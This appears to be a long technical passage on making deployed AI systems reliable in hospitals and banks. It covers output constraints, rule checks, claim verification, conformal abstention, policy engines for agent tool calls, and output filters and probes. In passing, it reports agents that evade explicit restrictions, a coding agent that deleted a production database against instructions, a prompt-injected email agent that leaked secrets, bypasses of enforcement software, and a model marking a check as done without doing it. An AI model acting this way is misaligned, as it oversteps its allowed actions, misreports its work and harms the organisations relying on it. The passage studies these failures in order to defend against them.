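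Much of the disagreement about masking may result from differences in scoring. Nguyen's team marked an answer wrong if software could not extract it from the required format, whereas Lee's team searched for the answer by other means when the format was broken. Masking looks better under the stricter marking, which is also more realistic for a hospital whose pharmacy system cannot read free text. The proof also holds only if the grammar allows the correct answer, and in the hydralazine case it does not. Lee's team recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason in free text and then put the result into the required format. The medication assistant could do the same, with masking only for the order itself.

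The effect of constraints on speed varies widely. Geng's team measured 15.4 milliseconds per token for an 8-billion-weight Llama model without constraints, about 30 with two common tools, and 6.4 with a third, Guidance, which fills in tokens that the format dictates without running the model for each one. The slowdown can grow on a busy server. *Pre³* (2025) reports that constraints raised latency from 92.23 to 147.64 milliseconds, a 60% increase, when the server handled 512 requests at once. For a medication order with three short fields, speed is unlikely to be the deciding factor.

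### Valid form, wrong values

The outcome that ought to worry deployers most is what *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema". In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by asking 21 models to extract particular facts, in a JSON format, from encyclopedia passages, text from scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which came top overall, kept to the format 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its individual values were exactly right, and only 46.9% of its answers were right in every field. On the meeting transcripts, which were much longer, no model got more than 23.7% of values right.

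The marking was strict. "United States" scored zero where the expected answer was "American", and a correct list in the wrong order also lost marks. The team also switched off the models' extended reasoning where it could. Deployers may therefore see fewer errors than these figures suggest, especially with newer models. However, a bank that reads account numbers from invoices needs exact matches.

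### Dose limits, allergy tables and other fixed checks

Ordinary software can check some values after the model has written them. To check a dose, it looks up the drug in a table, picks the row that fits the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and compares the numbers. An allergy check has to follow links from the drug to its ingredients and from the ingredients to the patient's list of allergies. An allergy to Percocet should bring up a warning for paracetamol because Percocet contains it, although the names look nothing alike. Interaction checks use a table of drugs that are dangerous together. A bank can similarly compare an account number with its list of suppliers, though stopping the payment requires rules on the agent's actions.

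If the table and the patient's record are correct, such a check will always catch a 50 mg dose when the limit is 10 mg. It will miss a dose that is within the limit but wrong for a reason nobody entered as data, and an order entered in the wrong patient's record if that patient could safely take the drug.

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a hospital's fixed rules on 100 real inpatient cases. Each case was checked on five points: the reason for the drug, the dose, contraindications, interactions, and risks for special groups such as patients with poor kidney function. A senior pharmacist with reference material found 37 problems among the 500 points. The hospital's rule system, which staff had maintained for over 20 years, found 25 of them (67.6%) and raised 23 false alarms, so 52.1% of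 its alerts were correct. It missed every problem in the special groups because the relevant facts were mostly in free-text notes, which the rules could not process.

The team's own system combines fixed database queries with a language model that reads the notes and writes the report. It found 26 of the 37 problems and raised 9 false alarms. Some of these concerned saline, which wards routinely use to dilute drugs and flush lines, although the package insert does not list these uses. When a rule depends on a value missing from the record, the system reports this, which is safer than letting the order pass. The same pharmacist, working from memory, found 17 problems and raised no false alarms. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because the pharmacist used that system's knowledge base to draw up the list of 37.

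Software can also send a faulty answer back to the model. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, put 320 invented clinical scenarios to three small open models and checked the 960 outputs for valid codes, units and dosing frequencies. When an output failed, the software prompted the model again, identifying the faulty field, up to three times. The share that passed rose from 89.0% to 99.0%. Of the 106 outputs that failed at first, 102 had notation problems, such as "BD" for twice a day where American systems expect "BID". Shen did not test whether the proposed treatments were right.

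One rule in that study required every output to state that someone had checked for allergies and interactions. A model can satisfy this rule by writing "true" without checking anything, and asking it to correct the field encourages this. The hospital's own software should do the lookup and then fill in the field.

### Matching each claim to its source

Free text has no fields to look up, so a checker first has to split it into separate claims. *CuraView* (2026) checks whether claims contradict the patient's record, but not whether they contradict medical knowledge, because the evidence for the first check is in a known place.

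In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a checker of this kind for summaries of hospital stays. For each statement, the software retrieves up to 50 related facts from the patient's notes, and a language model decides whether they support the statement, fail to support it or do not address it. In one summary, a model had written that a patient was given a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nurses' notes, the tube was for a procedure, and the checker marked the statement as unsupported.

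The team tested the checker on 13,290 statements about 100 patients, each labelled by three clinicians. On model-written summaries, its verdicts agreed with the clinicians' final labels for up to 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. Most statements in those summaries were true to the record, so a checker can score well overall and still miss many of the false ones. The clinicians also had difficulty with false statements. For single claims that at least one of them had marked as unsupported, agreement was only 34%. Agreement is bound to be low among claims selected this way, but the figure still suggests that whether a claim is unsupported is often a matter of opinion.

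The method treats the record as the truth, so a wrong diagnosis copied from note to note will count as support. It also checks only what the summary contains. In the military case, it could catch "confirmed" where the original report has "possibly", but not the missing report about the families. An officer's staff could run the comparison in reverse, checking whether each claim in the reports appears in the summary. This would produce a long list of omissions, since a summary is supposed to leave most things out, and the hard part would be deciding which ones matter.

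Checking claims against medical knowledge is less reliable. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared each claim with excerpts from European guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that failed. The team ran this three times with each of four ways of retrieving excerpts and reviewed all 606 flagged claims. Of these, 284 were real errors, 235 had been flagged by mistake, and 87 matched another source or a different version of the guideline. Counting every flagged claim as an error would have given about twice the real number.

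The checker also missed many real errors. A single run caught 36–41% of them, and three runs together caught 71–80%. Genuine errors in final answers fell to 1.7%, but about 35% of those came from the rewriting. After a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, the team estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. The 1.7% can hardly include errors of this kind, because at a 3.2% error rate, 28% of answers with ten independent claims would contain at least one mistake. For drafts that a clinician will read anyway, marking doubtful claims may be wiser than letting the system rewrite them.

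### Checking answers against written rules

Some written rules are precise enough for software to test an answer by logic. Suppose a bank refunds a certain fee only if the customer asks within 60 days and has held the account for at least 12 months:

refund → (days ≤ 60) ∧ (months ≥ 12)

A bank's assistant promises a refund to a customer of 8 months who asks for one after 20 days. A program called a solver takes the refund rule, the facts (days = 20, months = 8) and the answer (refund = true), and finds that they cannot all be true. It gives the same result every time. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) applies the same method to medical trials. A language model turns the entry criteria and the patient's notes into formulas, and the solver determines whether the patient can join.

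The translation is the weak point, because the solver will approve the promise if the model writes "months ≥ 2" or takes the wrong account age from the conversation. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that models could explain the access rules of cloud systems fluently but could not write them precisely, even from their own explanations. They propose a tool that describes in readable form exactly which requests a policy allows. In the hardest part of a user study, it raised people's accuracy at reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

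A second model can check the translation too. In *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), when a model judged that a formula agreed with the text, it was right in 96% of the cases the researchers could settle, though it had accepted only 30 checks in all. Translating each rule once, instead of for every case, probably helps. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a model writes rules from legal texts, with citations, and a solver then applies them to every applicant, so lawyers have a single set of rules to review. Vague guidelines, such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" in *interwhen* (2026), are still hard to check this way.

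### Confidence scores

When an answer cannot be checked against a table or rule, the deployer can still withhold it if confidence is too low. This is called abstention. The case then goes to a person, so the number of available reviewers limits how often the system can abstain.

Abstention needs a confidence score. The simplest is the probability that the model gave to its answer. Another comes from asking the same question several times and seeing how far the answers agree. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends a version called semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed. It sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and computes

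H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers give 5 mg in different words, H is 0. If eight give 5 mg and two give 10 mg, H is 0.50. A higher value means more disagreement and usually a less reliable answer.

A model can also be consistently wrong. If it misreads a child's weight of 40 pounds as 40 kilograms, it may give the same excessive dose ten times, in which case H will be 0. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that entropy scores are not enough by themselves.

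Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models become less certain when they should. They took multiple-choice questions from two medical collections and used four versions of each: the original, one with an extra option to abstain, one without a key piece of clinical information, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses some of the questions to set a cut-off and then, for each remaining question, lists every option that passes it. The cut-off is set so that the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. A list of one option means high confidence, and a longer list means doubt.

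Even accurate models often failed to abstain when they should have. Removing information needed to answer changed the models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. Part of the difference may arise because an extra option adds a candidate to the list. But it is a bad sign for hospitals if a score responds more to the choice of options than to missing facts about the patient. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning prompts brought little improvement. The evaluation excluded OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not release the token probabilities that the method needs, and a hospital using such a model through an API would have the same problem.

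There is still little evidence from hospitals. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 publications, of which only five had tested anything. The rest were reviews, concept papers or expert opinion.

### Setting the threshold

A deployer who has a score still has to decide how high it must be before the system answers. A higher threshold means fewer wrong answers but more cases for people to handle. The figures below are invented and describe a hospital that tried four thresholds on 999 cases with known answers.

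| Threshold | Answered | Answered and wrong (k) | (k + 1)/(n + 1) | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 930 | 41 | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.7 | 850 | 27 | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 760 | 19 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 520 | 8 | 0.9% | 1.5% |

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, turns such a table into a guarantee. (*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies it to reasoning models.) The deployer chooses a target α for the rate of cases that the system answers wrongly. With n test cases, of which k are answered and wrong at some threshold, the threshold is acceptable if

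(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

For n = 999 and α = 2%, k can be at most 19, because 20/1,000 is exactly 2%. The hospital would choose 0.8, the lowest threshold in the table that passes. With fewer than 49 test cases, it would have to withhold every answer, since even k = 0 gives more than 2%.

The extra 1 stands for the next patient, whose result nobody knows yet. The rule counts this case as a wrong answer, the worst outcome, so at most k + 1 of the n + 1 cases are answered wrongly. If the next case comes from the same source as the test cases, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1). The full proof also accounts for the deployer choosing the threshold after seeing the results. It requires that raising the threshold never increases k, which is true here because a higher threshold only withholds more answers.

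### What the 2% covers

The target applies to all cases, including those the system withholds, so it does not limit the error rate among the answers clinicians see. That rate is 2.5% at the hospital's chosen threshold, but it can be much higher in other systems. A system that answers only 200 of 1,000 cases and gets 20 of them wrong also meets a 2% target, although 10% of its answers are wrong.

The guarantee also does not protect any particular patient or group. If 50 of the 1,000 patients are children and all 20 errors affect children, the system is wrong for 40% of children and still meets the target. The 2% is an average over the sets of test cases the hospital might have collected, so with one particular set of 999, the true rate at the chosen threshold could easily be 2.4%.

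Some methods do limit errors among answered cases. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one called COIN, which keeps that rate below a target with high probability. Such a target has a price that no method can avoid. If a model is wrong in a share μ of all cases and the deployer wants an error rate of at most α among its answers, the system must withhold at least

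(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all cases. This minimum assumes that every withheld answer would have been wrong, and real scores are not that good. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) works it out for a task of finding names in text, with a target of 10%. A model with 72 billion weights, wrong 24% of the time, must withhold at least 15.6% of cases. A model with 3 billion weights, wrong 42% of the time, must withhold at least 35.6%.

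The guarantee also depends on who decided which test answers were wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes this point about database queries, where the reported risk changes with how the answers are marked. In a hospital, if the clinicians who mark the test cases overlook doses that are too high for patients with weak kidneys, the certified 2% doesn't include those errors.

All of this holds only while new cases resemble the test cases. A new clinic with sicker patients, a rewritten system prompt or a new model version ends the guarantee, and the formula does not detect the change. The hospital would then need freshly marked cases and a new threshold. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) offers a method that keeps adjusting as cases come in, even if they change unpredictably, but it needs at least some feedback on its answers. A bank usually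 gets such feedback, because it hears about it when a supplier does not get paid, but a hospital may never learn that a dose was somewhat too high.

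## Enforcing rules on an agent's actions and data

An agent's mistaken tool call may lose money as soon as it runs, so each call has to be checked first. A policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, allows, blocks or escalates each call according to written rules. If no call can bypass the engine, its rules apply whatever text the model has read. Writing the rules is the hard part, and nobody can write an exact rule for some of the most important conditions, such as whether a drug suits a patient.

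### Why a written instruction does not bind an agent

A rule in a system prompt makes a forbidden tool call less likely, but if the model writes the call anyway, the software will execute it. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent with the access rights to delete a production database did so despite clear instructions to change nothing.

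Li and colleagues measured how often an agent continues despite an explicit restriction. Their benchmark, ControlBench, has 900 high-risk tasks in six categories, such as evading compliance rules or gathering information about internal systems. The agent fails a task if it continues the forbidden action. An agent running on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, failed 63% of the tasks. The failure rate was still 58% with one set of added safeguards and 59% with another. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the same goal, as if the restriction were only a preference.

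The 63% failure rate includes more than ignored restrictions. The team generated many of the tasks from adversarial prompts, so a failure can mean that the agent helped with a harmful request, ignored a restriction, or both. The rate would probably be lower at a bank whose own staff give the instructions.

Agents also break rules when nobody is trying to make them. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied an agent that handles airline bookings in a simulation. Its cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, whether or not the fare rules allow it, and the rules appear only in a document that the model is told to follow. With GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any error message, so the task would look successful to someone reading the record.

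Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested prompt injection on an email agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. They prompted the agent not to leak data, then gave it a document containing a hidden instruction disguised as part of a compliance audit. In all five trials, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker.

Stronger models are better at resisting prompt injection. In *Trident* (2026), an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood every attack on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. But 12.9% of attacks succeeded on ReplanInject, a new benchmark in which the agent usually has to take part of its plan from the document that carries the attack. *Trident* leaves out the latest models because vendors train them against attacks of this kind. A bank using one would probably see fewer attacks succeed,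 but it couldn't be sure that an attack in any given invoice would fail.

### How a policy engine handles a tool call

The bank's payment agent might go through these steps for one invoice:

1. The agent writes a tool call to pay £900 to a supplier's account.
2. Software at an enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system, and sends the engine a description: which agent is asking, on whose behalf, for which tool, and with what details.
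3. The engine compares the description with the rules and with any facts they need, such as the list of approved suppliers. No language model takes part, and the same facts always give the same result.
4. The engine allows the call, blocks it or escalates it to a person. If it blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can try something the rules permit.
5. The engine logs its decision, including the rule that applied.
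6. If any part of this breaks down, the payment does not go out. Engineers call this failing closed.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that denies a request whenever it meets an internal error, a timeout or a missing rule. Its log stores a fingerprint of the whole rule set, so an investigator can later establish which rules were in force. Speed is rarely an obstacle. In customer-service tests, the engine that Palumbo's team built typically took less than a millisecond per decision.

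Some engines fail open, meaning they let a call proceed if the check crashes. Reddy and colleagues chose this because they did not want to introduce new false blocks. That is reasonable in a booking simulation, but not for payments. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Shaw's own system, Oathpost, which by default also lets the call proceed and raises an alert.

Shaw's test also shows that a correct rule can fail because of the software that carries calls to it. Oathpost can intercept calls at four places, including inside the agent's own code and on its network connection. Shaw sent the same cases through all four and compared the decisions and logs. They matched in 1,865 comparisons, with one exception. At the interception point for coding agents, any whole number of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more stopped the software from consulting the engine. Sessions set to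 fail closed refused the call but kept no record of the decision. Other sessions did not stop the call and only increased a counter of missing records, so an agent could evade a correct limit by writing one such number.

### Payment limits need a memory

Suppose the bank's only rule is a limit of £1,000 per payment. An agent that a forged set of invoices has misled, or that is simply stuck in a loop, sends twelve payments of £900. Each one passes, and £10,800 leaves the bank. The engine has to remember what it has already allowed. If T is the total sent so far today and a is the next amount, the rule becomes:

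allow if a ≤ £1,000 and T + a ≤ £5,000

The daily limit of £5,000 is invented. With it, five payments of £900 go through, making £4,500. The sixth would bring the total to £5,400, so the engine escalates it. The most the agent can lose in a day without a person's involvement is now £5,000. (Regulators require some limits of this kind for automated trading, but the bank sets its own for supplier payments.)

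If the bank totalled payments only by payee, it would miss a thief who spreads them over twelve accounts, and if it totalled them only by agent, it would miss one who deceives several agents at once. It probably needs both of these totals and an overall one. The bank can also limit the number of calls. One of Shaw's example rules allows three calls a minute and treats three identical calls within five minutes as a loop.

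Two payments checked at the same moment could also exceed the limit together. If the total stands at £3,600, each of two £900 payments would pass because it would bring the total to only £4,500, but both would bring it to £5,400. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a rule language for agents, deals with this by locking the engine so that it handles one call at a time. A call still counts against the limit if it fails after the engine has allowed it.

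Memory allows rules about the order of steps as well as totals. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A plain list of permitted tools has to include the one that sends money, so it lets the agent pay any amount to anyone. In the paper's system, a rule can require the agent to look up past transactions first, then send money only to a person and in an amount found there. A language model writes such rules for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. It writes them before the agent reads anything else, so injected text cannot influence them.

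Tiffany and colleagues then assumed that an attacker controlled the agent completely and checked which attacks the rules would still permit. The rules excluded 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. On Toolathlon, a plain list of tools excluded about half as many. The agent's task success rate stayed within a few percentage points of an unrestricted agent's. Writing new rules for each request suits a general assistant, but the payment agent does only one job, so the bank can write its rules once and have people review them.

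### Keeping client data inside the bank

The bank may also want a rule that once the agent has read a client file, it can send nothing outside the bank without a person's approval. The simplest way to enforce this is a marker that switches on when the agent opens such a file. From then on, the engine escalates every outgoing message, even a note asking a supplier for its opening hours.

A finer rule follows the data. FORGE, the engine that Palumbo's team built, keeps a record of which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced each later one. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. In words close to Datalog, the bank's rule would be:

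- Block an action if it sends something outside, carries client data and has no approval.
- An event carries client data if it reads a client file.
- An event carries client data if it depends on another event that does.

The last line makes the label spread. If the agent summarises a client file, the summary carries the label, and so does an email drafted from the summary. Renaming or rewording the data does not remove the label.

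A language model's output may depend on everything in its context, so FORGE treats each message as depending on all the messages the model received before it. In one long conversation, the finer rule will therefore block nearly as much as the simple marker. It makes more of a difference when the bank handles each client file with a separate agent or in a new conversation.

This kind of tracking stops most attacks, but the agent also completes fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, FORGE's data-flow rules reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. When there was no attack, they also reduced the share of tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. An older, stricter kind of data-flow policy reduced it to 33.2%. Handing about one task in five to a person may be acceptable for an agent that handles client files, but people would soon switch off the controls on a general office assistant that failed that often.

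Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE never allows an action that the rules forbid, provided that every relevant action passes through the engine and the facts given to the engine describe events correctly. If someone has stored a client file in a folder for public documents, the label never appears and the engine allows the email.

### Separating instructions from data

Data-flow rules limit what a misled agent can do, while CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tries to prevent untrusted text from changing the agent's plan at all. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a planning model that writes a short program from the trusted request, and a separate quarantined model that processes the untrusted text but cannot influence the program's steps. To pay an invoice, the program might read the document, use the quarantined model to extract the supplier's name and the amount, look up the supplier's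 account and make the payment. A hidden instruction in the invoice to "also pay this account" adds no step, because the planning model never reads it.

The hidden line could still trick the quarantined model into returning a false account number. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks the tags against rules at every tool call. The bank's rule would require the account number to come from its own supplier database. A number taken from the invoice would fail the check even if it looked normal.

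*Trident* compares CaMeL with later designs. One of them, FIDES, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and hides untrusted values from the planning model. The figures below are for agents running on GPT-4.1 under attack, with every request for human approval assumed to be granted.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
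|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but on ReplanInject it also kept most of the work from getting done. It has to settle its plan before it reads anything, and these tasks are instructions like "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". In 574 of 1,215 runs, its rules blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, because it writes whole programs. These problems need not matter to a bank that pays every invoice by the same procedure, but CaMeL would be a poor fit for an agent that answers suppliers' emails.

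Trident allows the plan to change, but only in response to answers that the quarantined model selects from a fixed list. For example, the planning model can have it check whether an email contains an invoice. The software counts how many bits of information these answers and any success or failure messages reveal. If the total cannot exceed b bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action, if everything else stays the same. The team has a computer-checked proof of this limit.

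The bound is looser than it sounds. The answers alone came to 19 to 26 bits in a typical ReplanInject run, depending on the model, and even 19 bits allow about half a million possible combinations of answers. The researchers acknowledge that the budgets never took effect in their main tests. Keeping the attacker's text from the planning model protected the agent, together with the rules and the requests for approval.

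In Trident, an administrator writes outer limits that neither the agent nor the user can change, and a third model narrows them for each task before the email is opened. Calls that satisfy the outer limits but not the narrower ones go to the user for approval, about once per task on ReplanInject. No attack on that benchmark succeeded with an idealised user who rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. The extra models raise the cost per ReplanInject task to between 10 and 24 US cents, compared with at most 4.5 cents for the undefended agent, but this is still very little for a bank to spend on a £900 payment.

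### Rules that improve the work, and rules that stop it

Blocking an agent's tool call can help it complete the task. Reddy and colleagues put four small checks, which they call gates, in front of the airline agent's tools. Before the agent changes anything, each gate reads the database and tests one rule, such as whether the fare allows a cancellation. The gates raised GPT-4o-mini's task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the team has not repeated that test. The agent did better because the blocked actions would have spoiled the task, and the gate's message let it choose another action.

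Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which intervened 161 times and was right every time. Another gate was right in only 5% of its interventions, which an average over all four would have hidden. The gates also added little in a retail simulation whose tools already refuse forbidden changes. This suggests that the bank should build its limits into the payment system itself where it can, so that they also apply to calls that reach it by another route.

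Coding rules by hand takes time, and organisations have far more rules on paper than in code. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate 88 written rules for a medical-records agent into Cedar, a rule language from Amazon Web Services. Hong and colleagues, who wrote the 88 rules, had coded only 23 by hand. In the new system, a fixed program rejects drafts with errors or contradictions, and another model judges whether each draft matches the original wording. If the engine that enforces the rules fails, it blocks the agent's action.

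The team then replayed recorded runs of the agent through the translated rules. Depending on the set-up, the rules blocked 94–100% of the ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. This may mean that the agents nearly always broke the written policy, that the rules are too strict, or some of each. The two rules that triggered most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and to get confirmation before writing anything. A live agent could have done this after being blocked, but a recorded one could not, and the team did not measure how many tasks would still have succeeded. The results so far show that translation can cover much more of a policy than hand-coding, but not that a ward could work with the rules.

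Some of the translated rules would suit the hospital's medication assistant. One limits each session to a single patient, which guards against entering an order in the wrong record, and another requires an allergy check before any drug order. However, Cedar does not store information between calls, so to catch the twelve payments, the bank would need other software to keep the running total and supply it with each request.

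### Machine-verified rules

As rules multiply, they can interact in ways their writers did not intend. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical proof to address this problem. The system, built mainly at Google DeepMind, is for agents that type commands on a computer. Because the text of a command may not reveal what it will do, Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and monitors what it reads and writes. Tether then applies the changes if the rules allow everything the command did, and discards them otherwise.

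Labels travel with the data. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because the report now carries the inventory's label.

The rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. For a policy of 24 rules, the team proved seven properties, including that data labelled secret never reaches an outside computer. The proofs cover every sequence of allowed actions, however long, which testing cannot do.

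Tether, a program that enforces written rules, blocked all 344 attacks within its scope on two benchmarks of realistic software work, and wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. A monitor that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to judge each command caught 91.6% of the attacks in its default form and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. With Tether's rules in its instructions, the monitor wrongly blocked only 3.5% of harmless runs, but it applied the rules less consistently than Tether did and caught 89.2% of the attacks.

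The team reached the perfect score after refining the rules by running them on the benchmarks' own recordings, so a deployer with new tasks should expect more errors at first. The score excludes database queries and programs left running in the background, although Tether can detect these and block them outright. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about files or networks, such as harmful changes to code that the agent has permission to edit. Among the excluded runs, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other involved behaviour that someone could judge only by reading the content.

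The proofs also rely on Tether's description of what a command did, which can be wrong. When the researchers had another agent try to bypass an early version, 40% of its attempts succeeded, partly because Tether did not account for one way of giving a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attempts succeeded. *Agenra*, whose core is also machine-verified, lists what users must still trust, including the translation of policies and the software that passes calls along.

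Even a low rate of false blocks can leave staff with many to review. If one run in 10,000 were an attack, a rate of 4.7% would mean about 470 false blocks for every attack. Staff who see that many may start to approve blocked actions without checking them. Shaw's system has an observe mode, which records what the rules would have blocked without blocking anything. The bank could use such a mode to find the rules that cause the most false blocks before they hold up real payments.

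### What cannot be an exact rule

Baracaldo sorts policies along three dimensions: whether the definition is strict or fuzzy, whether enforcement is hard (a fixed program) or soft (a model's judgement), and where in the system enforcement happens. She advises using hard enforcement wherever the definition allows it. Enforcing a strict rule through a prompt loses the guarantee that a fixed program could provide. For a fuzzy rule, a model's judgement may be the best option available.

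The bank's payment limits and the hospital's dose and allergy checks are strict, and so is the rule on client data, as long as the files are labelled correctly. "Clinically appropriate" is different because it depends on how ill the patient is, what other treatments have failed and what the patient wants, and two good doctors may disagree. A programmer could replace it with something checkable, such as "the diagnosis is on the drug's approved list", but that different rule would block a sound prescription for an unlisted diagnosis and allow a pointless one for a listed diagnosis.

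An engine can pass such a question to a language model. *Sapien* does this with narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A rule can also use a detector that estimates how risky an action is. The engine will enforce the answer without fail, even if the answer is wrong.

Translating written policy into rules is a weak point here too, as it is when software checks answers by logic. Palumbo and colleagues give no guarantee for rules that a model has translated, but they check that every written requirement has a rule and every rule has a written requirement. People also have to notice what the original policy left out. If the bank's policy never mentions refunds, a thief can take money through refunds even when the engine enforces the policy perfectly.

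Strict rules also need exceptions. Hospitals already have "break-the-glass" policies, which let an emergency doctor open the record of someone who is not normally their patient, because a refusal could be fatal. Joshi and colleagues point out that common policy engines can only allow or deny an action. They have no built-in way to express a duty that follows from a permitted action, such as telling the head of security after installing software, or to specify when someone may waive that duty. The prototype can express both. But it leaves the agent to carry out the duty, and can only raise an alarm if the agent misses the deadline.

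Some harm involves no forbidden action. *Trident* lists misleading summaries among the attacks it does not stop, because they cause no tool call. A policy engine can control which reports the military tool opens and who receives its summaries, but a summary that misstates a report breaks no rule about actions.

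## Output filters and monitoring during use

A deployer has to rely on estimates where no exact rule applies, such as when judging whether a summary is misleading. A runtime monitor checks a model's inputs, outputs, internal states or actions during use and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. An output filter is the simplest kind. Vendors have made monitors much cheaper since 2025, mainly to detect people misusing their models. But when dangerous outputs are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms.

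### Why most alarms are false

A filter is a classifier that sorts responses into dangerous and harmless by comparing a score with a threshold. Two rates describe its accuracy. The detection rate (d) is the share of dangerous responses it catches, and the false-alarm rate (f) is the share of harmless responses it flags.

Suppose that 100 of a million responses are dangerous, and that a filter catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 99 dangerous responses and misses one. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless responses, which is 9,999. Of the 10,098 alarms, fewer than 1% are real. In general, if a share p of all responses is dangerous, then

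share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

A better detection rate would hardly help, because catching all 100 would add only one real alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

A larger share of the same filter's alarms is real where errors are more common. If a hospital's assistant drafts 2,000 medication orders a day and two are wrong, a filter with the same error rates would raise about 22 alarms a day, about two of them real. A pharmacist could check 22 orders, but the hospital would first need a filter that detects wrong doses, and vendors' filters are built to detect other things.

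Whoever sets the threshold has to weigh false alarms against missed dangers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for detecting cyberattack requests at Google DeepMind, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A hospital would probably give more weight to missed errors, since missing a tenfold dose does far more harm than taking up a few minutes of a pharmacist's time.

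### Probes that read activations

Checking every response with a second language model can double the cost if that model is as capable as the first. An activation probe is far cheaper because it uses numbers the model has already computed. Steering changes the activations, while a probe only reads them. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

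score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Engineers train w and b on conversations labelled harmful or harmless, so that harmful ones score close to 1. For example, if h is (1.2, 0.4, 0.5), w is (2, −1, 1) and b is −1, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82. That score would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a probe at Anthropic that reads every layer at every token. It averages its results over neighbouring tokens, so that an alarm requires persistent evidence rather than one odd token that scores high by chance. They estimate that such a probe needs thousands of times less computing than even a small separate classifier.

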